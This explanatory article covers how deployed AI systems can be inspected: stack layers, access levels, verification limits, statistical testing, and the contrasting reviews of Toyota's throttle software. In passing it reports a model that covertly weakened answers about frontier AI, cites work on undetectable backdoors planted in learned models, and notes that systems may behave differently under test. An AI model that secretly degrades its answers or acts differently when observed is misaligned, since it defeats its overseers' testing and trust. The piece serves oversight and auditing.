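# Inspecting deployed AI systems: why taking them apart is not enough, and how independent technical review works

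## What a deployed AI system is made of and what inspecting it means

A deployed AI system is a product in use, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, built from ordinary software around a trained neural network. Inspecting one means finding out what it does, and why, well enough to compare it with what its developer promised or what a buyer or a law requires. Engineers' most thorough method of inspecting a machine is to take it apart, but only some of that method works for AI systems.

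The FAA's *Reciprocating Engine Overhaul Terminology and Standards* (2007), a circular from the US aviation regulator, describes how piston aircraft engines are overhauled. In a major overhaul, a workshop dismantles the engine completely, inspects it, repairs it as needed, reassembles it, tests it and approves it for return to service. A table of limits in the manufacturer's manual lists the parts that wear, with minimum and maximum figures for their dimensions and for the clearances between surfaces that meet. One set of figures applies to new parts, and another, the service limits, shows how much wear is permissible. Under the eCFR's *Records of overhaul and rebuilding*, a section of the US federal regulations, nobody may record an engine as "overhauled" unless it has been disassembled, cleaned, inspected, reassembled and tested to approved or acceptable standards.

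This works because an engine has separable parts, and a piston on the bench is the same piston that ran in the cylinder. Each part also has a drawing that shows what the designer intended, with a tolerance for each dimension, so a mechanic with a gauge can pass or reject the part without knowing how to design an engine. Mechanics still test the whole engine at the end of the overhaul.

### One chat request, layer by layer

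Engineers use the word "stack" for all the layers that produce a system's behaviour, from the chips to the product on the screen. Suppose someone types a question into Claude, the US company Anthropic's chatbot, whose stack is partly publicly documented.

Before the product passes a question to the model, it adds a system prompt. This contains standing instructions in plain English, with facts about current products and directions on how to behave. It is the easiest layer to read, but only part of it is public. Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* gives one version for current models, which some chats use when web search is off. Other chats use versions that the page omits. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noted in September that Anthropic publishes no such prompts for its coding tool, Claude Code.

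The system prompt is part of the harness, the product software around a model, which also handles its memory, tools and settings. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally revealed how large a harness can be when it uploaded the original source code of its coding tool, Claude Code, to a public software library instead of only the finished version that computers run. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents*, the code covered permissions, layers of memory, background tasks and the coordination of several agents, and people were analysing it within hours. The leak did not include the model. Harnesses also matter to performance. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it attributed a 1.9-fold speed-up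 on one set of computer tasks to the model and an updated harness together.

Routing software then directs the request, so the same words typed by two people may be processed in different ways or on different servers. At its launch in August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 automatically routed requests to either a quick answer or deeper reasoning, which 9to5Mac considered its defining feature. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an account of faults in August and September 2025, describes separate server pools for short and very long inputs. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

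Safety filters check the traffic for misuse. In Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the filters are classifiers. Anthropic describes these as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. Their behaviour, like the main model's, comes from training on data. Anthropic explained in a later post that a classifier has to learn the difference between topics in and out of scope. At launch, when a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The user saw a notice and a label naming the model that had answered, according to help text quoted by Constellation Research. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model to selected customers as Claude Mythos 5, with some filters lifted, so an examiner who had only the model could not tell the two products apart.

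Fable 5 launched with one further safeguard, which operated without notice. When a request concerned building frontier AI models, Anthropic's software deliberately weakened the answer. The company disclosed this in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that researchers protested within hours, and that Anthropic apologised and decided to make the safeguard visible. The company estimated that it affected about 0.03% of traffic. An outsider could discover the safeguard much more easily by reading the system card paragraph than by sending test questions. A tester would have had to hit on the right subject, notice that the answers were poor, and then rule out the possibility that the model was simply bad at the task.

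A filter can also be hard to separate from the model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that a probe in the later Claude Opus 5 monitors the model's activations on every request. Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing one input. An examiner cannot test such a filter on text alone, because its input exists only when the main model runs.

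Serving software now runs the model, a step that engineers call inference. The network takes the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be a piece of a word). The software draws one word at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Anthropic's servers narrow the draw with "top-p sampling", which keeps words in order from most to least likely until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and discards the rest. Changing the threshold can change the answers even if the model stays the same. Because the draw is random, one reply is only a sample, so an examiner who wants to know how a system usually responds has to ask many times.

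Below this, a compiler translates the model's operations into instructions for a particular kind of chip. Google's TPU chips use a compiler called XLA, which can alter the arithmetic. Anthropic's models compute word probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but XLA may convert some of those operations to 32 bits for speed. At one time, this mismatch occasionally made the most likely word disappear. Claude runs on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and each model is too large for a single chip, so Anthropic splits it across tens of chips or more. Some customers reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, so taking the whole system apart would require the consent of several companies.

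Finally, the model's output may call for a tool, such as a web search, which may return a page that a stranger edited that morning. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists what a developer could show to outside examiners. The last column of the table below follows that list for the harness, filters, serving software and weights (the numbers inside the network). Its entries in the other rows are based on how each layer works.

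| Layer | Who makes it | Form | What an examiner could see, with permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and harness | The developer, or a firm building on its model | Source code; a finished version for users; instructions in English | System prompt, tool settings, design of the harness |
| Routing | The developer | Code and configuration | Logs of which model and server handled a request |
| Safety filters | The developer, through training | Weights of smaller models; thresholds | Each filter's response to a request, or the filter itself |
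| Serving software | The developer | Code and configuration | Sampling settings, probabilities of candidate words |
| Compiler | Usually the chip maker | A program | The instructions it produces; its source, if the maker shares it |
| Chips | Amazon, Google, Nvidia | Hardware | Which kind of chip ran a request |
| Model | The developer, through training | Weights | Every weight and activation |
| Tools | The developer and third parties | Programs, websites, databases | Logs of calls and results |

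### How weights differ from code

People wrote most of the code in these layers, each part for a specific purpose. A bank's programmer who wants to block payments from empty accounts writes a line that checks for that condition. A reader can find the line, understand it, and work out what would happen if it were different. A compiler turns this source code into machine instructions that are far harder to read, but the source still exists somewhere, and Claude Code's source leaked.

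Weights have no readable original behind them. Developers choose the network's shape and write a training program. The program usually starts from random numbers, runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this a vast number of times. The basic step in the finished network is

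h′ = f(Wh + b)

where h is the list of numbers coming in, W is a grid of weights, b is a further list of weights, f is a simple fixed function (one common choice replaces negative numbers with zero), and h′ is the list that goes on to the next step. Language models add a mechanism called attention, which combines information from different words, again with learned weights. The code for all this is short, and it is the same code whether the model is translating a poem or refusing a request. What differs between a good model and a useless one of the same shape is the values in W and b. One weight can take part in computing a great many unrelated answers, and one behaviour can depend on a great many weights.

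A model also contains a great many numbers. Someone who read one per second without sleeping would need about 2,200 years to read a model with 70 billion parameters, as weights are usually called when describing a model's size. They would find no rules, because no number has a name or comment attached and none means anything alone.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Outsiders can then run, alter and measure the model without asking permission, but they face the same 70 billion unlabelled numbers as the developer. The closest thing to source code is the training program and its data, which show how the weights were produced but not what they do. Researchers can recover some structure by analysing activations, though this is closer to experimental science than to reading code.

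The comparison with the engine holds for some layers but not others. An examiner can take many filters out and test them separately, and can check the harness against a written specification if the developer has one. Nobody decided what each number in the weights should be, so an examiner has no specified values to check them against. A developer can set limits on behaviour, such as a maximum rate of wrong answers on a test, but those apply to the assembled system.

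### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took the vocabulary of software testing and extended it to AI:

- Black-box access lets the examiner send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else.
- White-box access adds the weights and activations, and the ability to train the model further.
- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: source code, training data, documents, deployment details and the results of internal tests. It can extend to help from the developer's staff.

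Grey-box access covers the many levels between black-box and white-box access, such as being able to see the probabilities of candidate words. The level closest to white-box, called "de facto white-box" access, lets an examiner run any analysis on the model through an interface but not copy its weights.

In the scheme of Casper and colleagues, neither white-box nor outside-the-box access includes the other. Having all of a model's weights does not let an examiner study the training data, nor does having every document let them query the model. With black-box access, an examiner also cannot see which subsystems are present, so they may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter.

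The labels are imprecise in practice. Charnock and colleagues count as black-box some arrangements that no ordinary customer has, such as switching the filters off or querying a version of the model that was never trained to refuse harmful requests, so two reports of "black-box testing" may describe quite different examinations. Charnock and colleagues also treat time as a separate dimension of access. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

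### Testing, audit and certification

A test runs the system on chosen inputs and records what happens. Anyone with access can do it, and the result is a measurement. An audit checks a system or an organisation against stated claims or criteria and ends in a reported finding. Some of the evidence may come from tests, and the rest from documents and interviews. Casper and colleagues similarly define AI audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific desiderata. Certification adds a formal declaration, by a body with recognised authority, that a product or organisation meets a named standard.

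In the engine workshop, running the engine is a test, comparing its parts and records with the manual is like an audit, and approving its return to service is like issuing a certificate. With AI systems, one of these often happens without the others. A developer can publish test scores that no one has audited. An organisation can also hold a certificate for its management procedures even though the certifier never ran its model, and such a certificate is no evidence about the model's answers.

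### Three causes of opacity

People who call AI systems "black boxes" may have any of three obstacles in mind, and each has a different remedy.

Secrecy is the simplest obstacle. Anthropic's unpublished system prompts are presumably in ordinary English, like the published ones, so anyone could read them if Anthropic posted them. However, Charnock and colleagues warn that disclosing details of filters could help attackers, and disclosing details of training could help competitors.

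Even after disclosure, a system's size and complexity make it hard to inspect. An examiner can read any line of a 500,000-line harness, but no one person can keep all of it in mind, and how the routing, compiler and chips interact may depend on circumstances that no single file describes. More examiners, more time and better tools reduce the problem, at least in principle.

Only learned components lack a readable design, but these include many of the safety filters as well as the main model. Neither full disclosure nor more time would solve the problem, because even someone who spent 2,200 years reading would find no readable design.

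A frontier model usually presents all three obstacles together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Simpler cases help separate them. Conventional software whose owner opens the source code to examiners is large and complex, but its code is not secret and it has no learned weights. A small neural network with published weights and data involves little secrecy and little complexity of scale, so whatever examiners still cannot explain about it must come mostly from the missing design.

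## What theory says about examining programs and neural networks

Even an examiner with every file in a system's stack and unlimited time to read them would face limits. Some of these limits follow from theorems about all software, and others are specific to neural networks.

### Rice's theorem

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property. For example, no program can always tell whether another program will ever print the word "password". The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains that word, which is easy to check.

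The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever finish. (If one could, a programmer could write a second program that uses it to check whether the second program itself will finish, and then does the opposite.) Suppose there were a perfect leak checker, which could read any program and report whether it ever prints a customer's password. To find out whether some program A finishes on input i, one could write a short program T that first runs A on i with A's output suppressed, and then prints the password. T prints the password exactly when A finishes, so checking T for leaks would show whether A finishes. Turing proved that no program can do this for every A and i, so no perfect leak checker can exist. The same argument works for other behaviours if T's second step is changed to produce them.

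The theorem shows that no single method can be right about every program, but it is still possible to prove something about a particular program. A checker can also handle every program if it sometimes returns "don't know" or errs only in a known direction. The type checkers in many programming languages err in a known direction, rejecting some harmless programs so that no program they accept can contain a type error.

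Finding a fault is also easier, in principle, than confirming that there is none. Anyone can confirm that a leaky program leaks by running it on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, until the password appears. No general method can confirm the absence of a leak in every program that never leaks. This follows from the Rice–Shapiro theorem, a generalisation of Rice's theorem. Roughly, a method can confirm a behaviour in every program that has it only if finitely many runs would reveal it.

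These theorems do not apply to a neural network on its own. One pass through a fixed network always finishes in a fixed number of steps, and the set of possible inputs is finite, so a computer could in principle try them all. But a model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5000 possible inputs, which is too many to try in practice. A deployed system also runs the network inside a loop of ordinary software that calls tools and feeds the results back to the network. That loop is a program, so the theorems apply to it.

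### Thompson's compiler

The program that runs may not match the source code an examiner reads. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and is itself a program translated by an earlier compiler. Thompson described a corrupted compiler that adds a hidden entrance to a certain program whenever it translates that program, and adds the same corruption to every new copy of the compiler. An examiner could then read all the source code of both and find nothing wrong, because the corruption exists only in the compiled files. Thompson added that an attacker could use lower-level tools in the same way, down to the code inside the processor.

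Programmers have since developed two main defenses. With reproducible builds, a project arranges its tools so that the same source code always produces the same file, bit for bit. Several people then compile the code separately and compare results. A mismatch shows that someone's copy or machine is suspect. This check fails if they all use the same corrupted compiler. David A. Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, handles that case by using a second, independently developed compiler. The examiner uses it to compile the suspect compiler's source code, uses the result to compile that source again, and compares the final file with the one the suspect compiler produces from that source. If the two files match, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source, unless both compilers carry the same corruption.

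Neither reply works well for weights. Training takes the place of the compiler, but an outsider would need all the data and a great many chips to repeat it. Even then, small differences in the order of the arithmetic would produce different weights unless the developer took special care. A second, independent training program would produce different weights even if everyone involved were honest, so a mismatch would prove nothing. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues also proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no feasible examination can find certain flaws planted in a learned model.

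### Formal verification

Formal verification is a way to prove a property of one particular program. It needs a mathematical description of how the program runs, called a model, and a precise statement of what the program should do, called a specification. Someone then writes a proof that the model meets the specification on every allowed input, and a small program called a proof checker checks each step of the proof.

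The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, written in about 8,700 lines of C code. Its developers proved that the code does exactly what its specification requires. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and runs to 200,000 lines. That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and few software projects could afford that much work.

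Language models have cut the cost of writing proofs. As Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, their mistakes do little harm here, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them crash it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for each of 239 such tests that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, not only the ones a fuzz test tries. The proofs rule out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions (checks that the programmer wrote into the code).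 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) begins with the broader need to "prove that code is free of bugs".

The guarantee holds within a model in which each program runs in a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. It covers only the library entry points that the fuzz tests use. The library's answers could still be wrong, because a function that returns a wrong number meets the specification as long as it doesn't crash or fail an assertion. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, lists further risks outside the proofs, including interactions between threads and hardware faults. Claude also prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs, so some of the proofs apply to repaired code rather than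 the versions people had installed. It could not prove some targets.

These are still large results for a few weeks' work. The proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Nobody will read them, but that doesn't matter if the checker, the model and the specifications are sound.

Anthropic acknowledged that most people run these libraries on other processors, x86 or ARM, and with a different standard library, glibc. Eight days later, Leip (2026) quoted this caveat in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, where he presented a proof for one program that does run on x86 with glibc. This took extra work. By his count, the routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions with 4 branches in the simpler library on RISC-V, and 316 instructions with 45 jumps in the glibc version his team analysed.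 Their proof assumes one specific processor and does not rule out a crash during start-up. Both teams worked on compiled programs, not source code, so their results do not depend on an honest or bug-free compiler. This is another reply to Thompson, although both teams still have to trust the hardware and the proof checker.

The specification can also be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write for a company that sells verification, but their argument does not depend on that. A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the model matches the real program or that the specification expresses what people want. In one of their examples, an AI system had to translate the faulty claim "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" into formal language (the right answer is 45). The AI declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x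 = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable. In another test that they cite, AI-written models of real systems scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on conformance to the actual code.

### Why learned components seldom have a specification

Anthropic and Theorem could reuse fuzz tests because "does not crash" means much the same for every library. Sometimes a fuller specification already exists. For example, OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format.

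Developers tend to train a network when nobody can write such a document. For example, no one can state in terms of pixel values which images show a stop sign. If someone could, developers could program the rule directly. Similarly, "do not help anyone build a weapon" is clear enough for a person to follow, but a proof would need a definition of "help" that determines whether any possible text counts as help.

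The exceptions are mostly networks whose inputs and outputs have a plain physical meaning. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The inputs describe the positions and courses of two aircraft, and the output is advice to turn or to carry on. An engineer can write down requirements for such a network, for example that it must never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of this kind.

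For images, researchers usually prove something weaker, called local robustness, which means that no tiny change to a particular picture will change the label the network gives it, though that label may be wrong. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest equivalent for chatbots, a set of test problems called safeNLP. One of its two networks has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The designers took sentences that ask this, generated rewordings, and used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box in that 30-dimensional space that contains a sentence and its rewordings. A verifier has to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. The network has only about 4,000 parameters,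 and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers or any rewording that falls outside the box.

### The cost of verifying a network

Even with a specification, verifying a network is computationally difficult. The networks that Katz and colleagues studied use ReLUs, functions that pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero otherwise. Once a verifier fixes which of the two each ReLU does, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, but n ReLUs give up to 2^n combinations. Each aircraft network had 300 ReLUs, so there were up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. The Reluplex method avoids checking most of these combinations by postponing the choice for each ReLU and often never making it.

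No shortcut of this kind helps with every network, as far as anyone knows. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method is guaranteed to solve NP-complete problems in a manageable (strictly, polynomial) time as they grow, and whether one exists is the open question of P versus NP. One set of problems in the 2025 competition illustrates the link by encoding random logic puzzles as small networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions, and solving it means finding true and false values that satisfy them all. Some permitted input raises the network's output to 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on all networks could therefore quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

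Current tools mostly compute bounds on a network's output and then split the problem into smaller cases. Suppose a tiny network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and the specification limits the output to 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a tool that bounds them separately gets a maximum of 2 and returns "don't know". If it splits the problem at x = 0, one of the terms is zero in each half, so the bound falls to 1, which proves that the network meets the specification. A large network may need a vast number of such splits, so the tools often run out of time. The competition's scoring allows for this by giving "don't know" zero points, while a correct answer earns 10 and a wrong answer loses 150.

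*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists networks that range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. A model with 70 billion parameters is some 500 times larger than the largest of these. Even that comparison makes the verification tools look more capable than they are, because some of the biggest networks have only two or five inputs, which leaves far less to search. Some of the questions about the 138-million-parameter network, an image classifier, concern a change to a single pixel.

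Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. The competition includes problems on two image-classifying transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers deliberately limited them to two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of test images correctly. For each image, the tools have 100 seconds to determine whether changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 could change the label.

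The tools are still improving. In 2025 the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. It won again in 2026, and the runner-up was a tool that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code. However, faster tools would not supply the missing specifications.

A proof about a network in exact arithmetic may also not quite hold for the network as it runs with a particular chip and compiler. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a specification on one machine but not on another, because different hardware rounded numbers differently. When they allowed a tolerance of one in a million, the number of wrong answers they counted against one tool, CORA, rose from 2 to 20. For 2026, the organisers fixed one software version for checking counterexamples, and conceded that the answer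 in borderline cases depends on the implementation.

### What clean tests can show

Without a proof, an examiner has to run the system and count failures. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of requests, and the examiner sends n requests drawn at random from the kind that users send. The chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run would be a surprising piece of luck. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that luck has a probability of 5%:

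(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 100,000 failures a day for a service that handles 100 million daily requests. The true number might be zero, but 3,000 clean tests are not enough to distinguish the two cases. If one of n tests fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n.

Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's hidden safeguard affected about 0.03% of traffic. By the same arithmetic, an outsider would have needed to send about 10,000 random requests to have a 95% chance of getting at least one affected answer.

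Engineers of critical systems aim for much lower failure rates, typically less than one failure in a billion demands, according to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. By the 3/n rule, that takes 3 billion tests without a failure. The service with 100 million requests a day would need someone to check every answer for a month. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers of conventional systems make up for the limits of testing with a near-complete understanding of how the system works. They consider this currently infeasible for machine learning, and they call proposals for AI with guaranteed safety speculative.

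All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is often doubtful. Users ask things that no tester thought of. Attackers search for inputs that fail and then repeat them, so a failure that is one in a billion among ordinary requests can happen as often as an attacker likes. The old count may not apply after a change to the model, the harness or a filter. The bound is also worthless if the system behaves differently under test.

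Bloomfield and Rushby propose relying less on the learned component and surrounding it with simpler systems, or guards, that can catch its failures. Engineers can build some guards conventionally and verify them. This works best where the forbidden outcome is easy to define, such as a payment above a set limit. A guard for a self-driving car, however, has to detect other vehicles, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this usually requires machine learning.

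## What experts found when given the source code of ordinary software

Courts and regulators have occasionally given outside experts the source code of an ordinary product and asked whether the software was at fault. Once experts have the code, the main obstacles are its size and complexity. In the best-documented case, two capable teams read the same Toyota engine software and formed very different opinions of it.

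### NASA's study of Toyota's throttle

Starting with the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical linkage between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with sensors, a motor and software. The throttle controls the engine's power by regulating how much air enters it. Drivers of many makes have complained of unintended acceleration. Between 2000 and 2010, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, received 426,911 complaints of all kinds from car owners. Experts classified 9,698 of them as unintended acceleration, and 3,054 of those concerned Toyotas. After hearings in Congress in early 2010, NHTSA asked NASA whether the electronics could be responsible.

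NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) lists 33 engineers and scientists on the team. They concentrated on the 2005 Camry with a four-cylinder engine. The study took ten months, and the software team had about four of them to examine more than 280,000 lines of code with comments in Japanese.

The NASA team ran three static-analysis tools, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it. One of them, Coverity, produced 418 warnings. The tools' warnings overlapped little, and none led to a cause of unintended acceleration. The team also modelled the parts of the program that seemed most likely to be at fault, such as the code that reads the pedal sensors, and used another tool to search through possible sequences of events. The problems this tool found could all occur only with unrealistic delays. The team did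 not start work on running Toyota's whole compiled program in a test environment until mid-July, a month before the software study ended, and got only intermediate results.

Other members of the team examined the hardware. They exposed six cars, all bought from owners who had complained, to electromagnetic fields several times stronger than those used in certification. Some engines slowed or stalled, but no throttle opened. When they took apart a faulty pedal from one complainant's car, they found that a tin whisker, a tiny crystal that can grow from tin plating, had partly short-circuited two sensor signals. In theory, one specific additional fault could then have caused unintended acceleration, but the team found no sign in warranty records that this was happening to drivers.

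NASA reported that proof that the electronic throttle had caused the large throttle openings owners described "could not be found with the hardware and software testing performed". The engineers did not consider the electronics a likely cause, but they added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". In their view, no reasonable amount of analysis or testing can prove that a modern car's electronics and software have no errors, so the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system".

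The U.S. Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, was less careful when it announced the results in February 2011. It quoted the transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, as saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." NASA had not found such a cause, but that did not prove there was none. LaHood's statement also covered Toyotas in general, but NASA had analysed mainly one version of one model and had not evaluated the standards and processes that Toyota used to manage hazards.

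### Michael Barr's review for the plaintiffs

Later in 2011, lawyers suing Toyota hired Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software, which is software built into devices. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr (2013) says that he led a team of seven engineers from January 2012 and produced a report of over 800 pages in April 2013. The team built on NASA's work and did several things NASA had lacked time for, such as studying the operating system's internals, running parts of the software in a processor simulator and testing the effects of faults in Camrys. They also read the code of the monitor chip, a second processor that checks the main one. Toyota had never reviewed that code. According to Barr's slides for his court testimony, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Toyota did not have a copy and NASA was not given one.

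The case that reached a jury concerned a crash in Oklahoma in September 2007. Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in a 2005 Camry when, the plaintiffs said, she lost control of the throttle. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a firm critical of both Toyota and NHTSA, recounts that she pulled the parking brake and left a 150-foot skid mark before the car hit an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Koopman (2014), a computer engineering professor who testified alongside Barr, notes that Toyota blamed driver error. Its lawyer suggested that Bookout had pumped the accelerator instead of the brake and realised too late. Toyota had recalled millions of cars for sticking accelerator pedals and floor mats that could trap them, but neither recall covered this model year.

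### The Task X argument

The Camry's main processor ran 24 tasks, small programs that took turns many times a second. The operating system recorded which of them were active, with one bit (a 0 or 1) for each. Barr argued as follows:

1. A software bug or a random hardware fault changes the bit for one task, so that it stops running, or "dies". In court this task was "Task X", because its real name was confidential.
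2. Task X calculates how far to open the throttle. Once it is dead, the accelerator pedal and the cruise control have no effect.
3. A different task moves the throttle motor. It keeps following the last command in memory, or a new value if something has corrupted that too.
4. The five fail-safe modes that NASA had described all run inside Task X, so they stop with it. Most of the code that records faults also depends on it.
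5. The watchdog, a timer that restarts the processor unless the software regularly checks in, does not detect the death of most tasks.
6. The monitor chip reacts to the death of Task X only when the driver presses or releases the brake. If the brake is already on when the task dies, even lightly, the chip does nothing until the driver's foot comes off it completely.

Tests on cars supported the later steps. In one, a Camry with cruise control set to 68 mph went above 90 mph after a task died, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. Across the tests, 15 of the 24 tasks died undetected at least once. Any combination of tasks can die, which makes more than 16 million (2^24) cases, each with countless possible timings. Testing could therefore cover only a sample.

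The first step had less support. Barr identified several kinds of defect that can corrupt memory, but he could not say with certainty which one had done so in Bookout's car. Restarting the engine clears the fault and leaves no record. He judged that the death of Task X was "more likely than not" the cause, partly because he had ruled out alternatives. Inspectors had found no mechanical problem, photographs showed no trapped floor mat, a witness described an alert driver using the brakes, and another expert calculated that the car should have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed.

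In October 2013 the jury found for the plaintiffs and awarded $1.5 million for each of the two victims. It also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", which made punitive damages possible. Toyota settled before the jury could set them. Barr noted that no other jury had yet heard evidence about defects in Toyota's software.

In 2016 another software specialist examined the trial record and concluded that it did not support Barr's causal claim, because of how the monitor chip behaves. If Task X dies and the driver then presses the brake, the chip forces the throttle to idle about 0.2 seconds later and stalls the engine about 3 seconds after that. With the throttle at idle, the brakes can stop the car. Barr's account therefore holds only if Bookout's foot was already on the brake when the task died and never came off completely, even while she pumped the pedal. Barr answered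 that many people who pump the brakes don't fully release them.

A driver who is braking is not normally pressing the accelerator, so the last throttle command would usually be small, and something must also have raised it. Barr's explanation was that one corruption event can do both kinds of damage. That is possible, but each extra condition makes the explanation less likely, and no measurement from the car confirms any of them. The critic had not seen Toyota's code and has since worked for several carmakers, but the argument about the brake uses only facts from the plaintiffs' own evidence. Barr made a strong case that the design was unsafe, but a much weaker case that it caused this crash.

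### Why the two inspections disagreed

NASA and Barr differed on several matters of fact about the 2005 Camry:

| Subject | NASA's account | Barr's account |
|---|---|---|
| Stack memory in use, at most | 41%, from Toyota's calculation | 94%, before counting recursion |
| Hardware that corrects memory errors | Present | Absent from the main processor's memory |
| Back-up copies of throttle variables | Present | Missing for the throttle command itself |
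| What resets the watchdog | The lowest-priority task, so a stalled system would be noticed | A routine triggered by a timer, which can continue when tasks have died |
| Breaches of MISRA, an industry set of coding rules | 7,134, from checking 35 rules | 81,514, from checking the 2004 edition |

The stack is memory for temporary data. When one function in a program calls another, it leaves its data there until the other finishes, so a long chain of calls takes more space. The Camry's stack had 4,096 bytes. An overflow would overwrite neighbouring memory, which according to Barr held the operating system's data.

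Toyota's 41% came from a tool called gstack, which calculated that the program needed at most 1,688 bytes. According to its manual, gstack could not handle recursion, where a function calls itself, directly or through other functions. Toyota's program used recursion in three places. NASA knew about this weakness and published it. Toyota answered that the recursion was limited and that the unused space left a margin for it. NASA's engineers traced one case by hand and found that it was doubly recursive, but they did not analyse the others.

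Barr's team redid the calculation. He said Toyota had missed some calls made through pointers (memory addresses that a program can look up as it runs), ignored about 350 library and assembly functions, and forgotten the space that the operating system needs to switch between tasks. Adding these brought the total to 94% of the stack, or about 3,850 bytes. That would not overflow the stack, but it leaves only about 250 bytes for recursion, a tenth of the margin in the figures that Toyota gave NASA. Barr's number is more credible because he listed what Toyota had left out and the tool's own manual gave reason to doubt the lower figure. It is still a calculated worst case. Toyota did not monitor the stack while the software ran, so there is no record of how full it got on the road.

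According to Safety Research & Strategies, Barr testified that Toyota had told NASA in an email that the 2005 Camry's memory had error correction. NASA then wrongly listed it among the defences against cosmic rays, which can flip bits in memory. Error correction is a property of the chip, so the engineers could have read every line of the software without finding the mistake.

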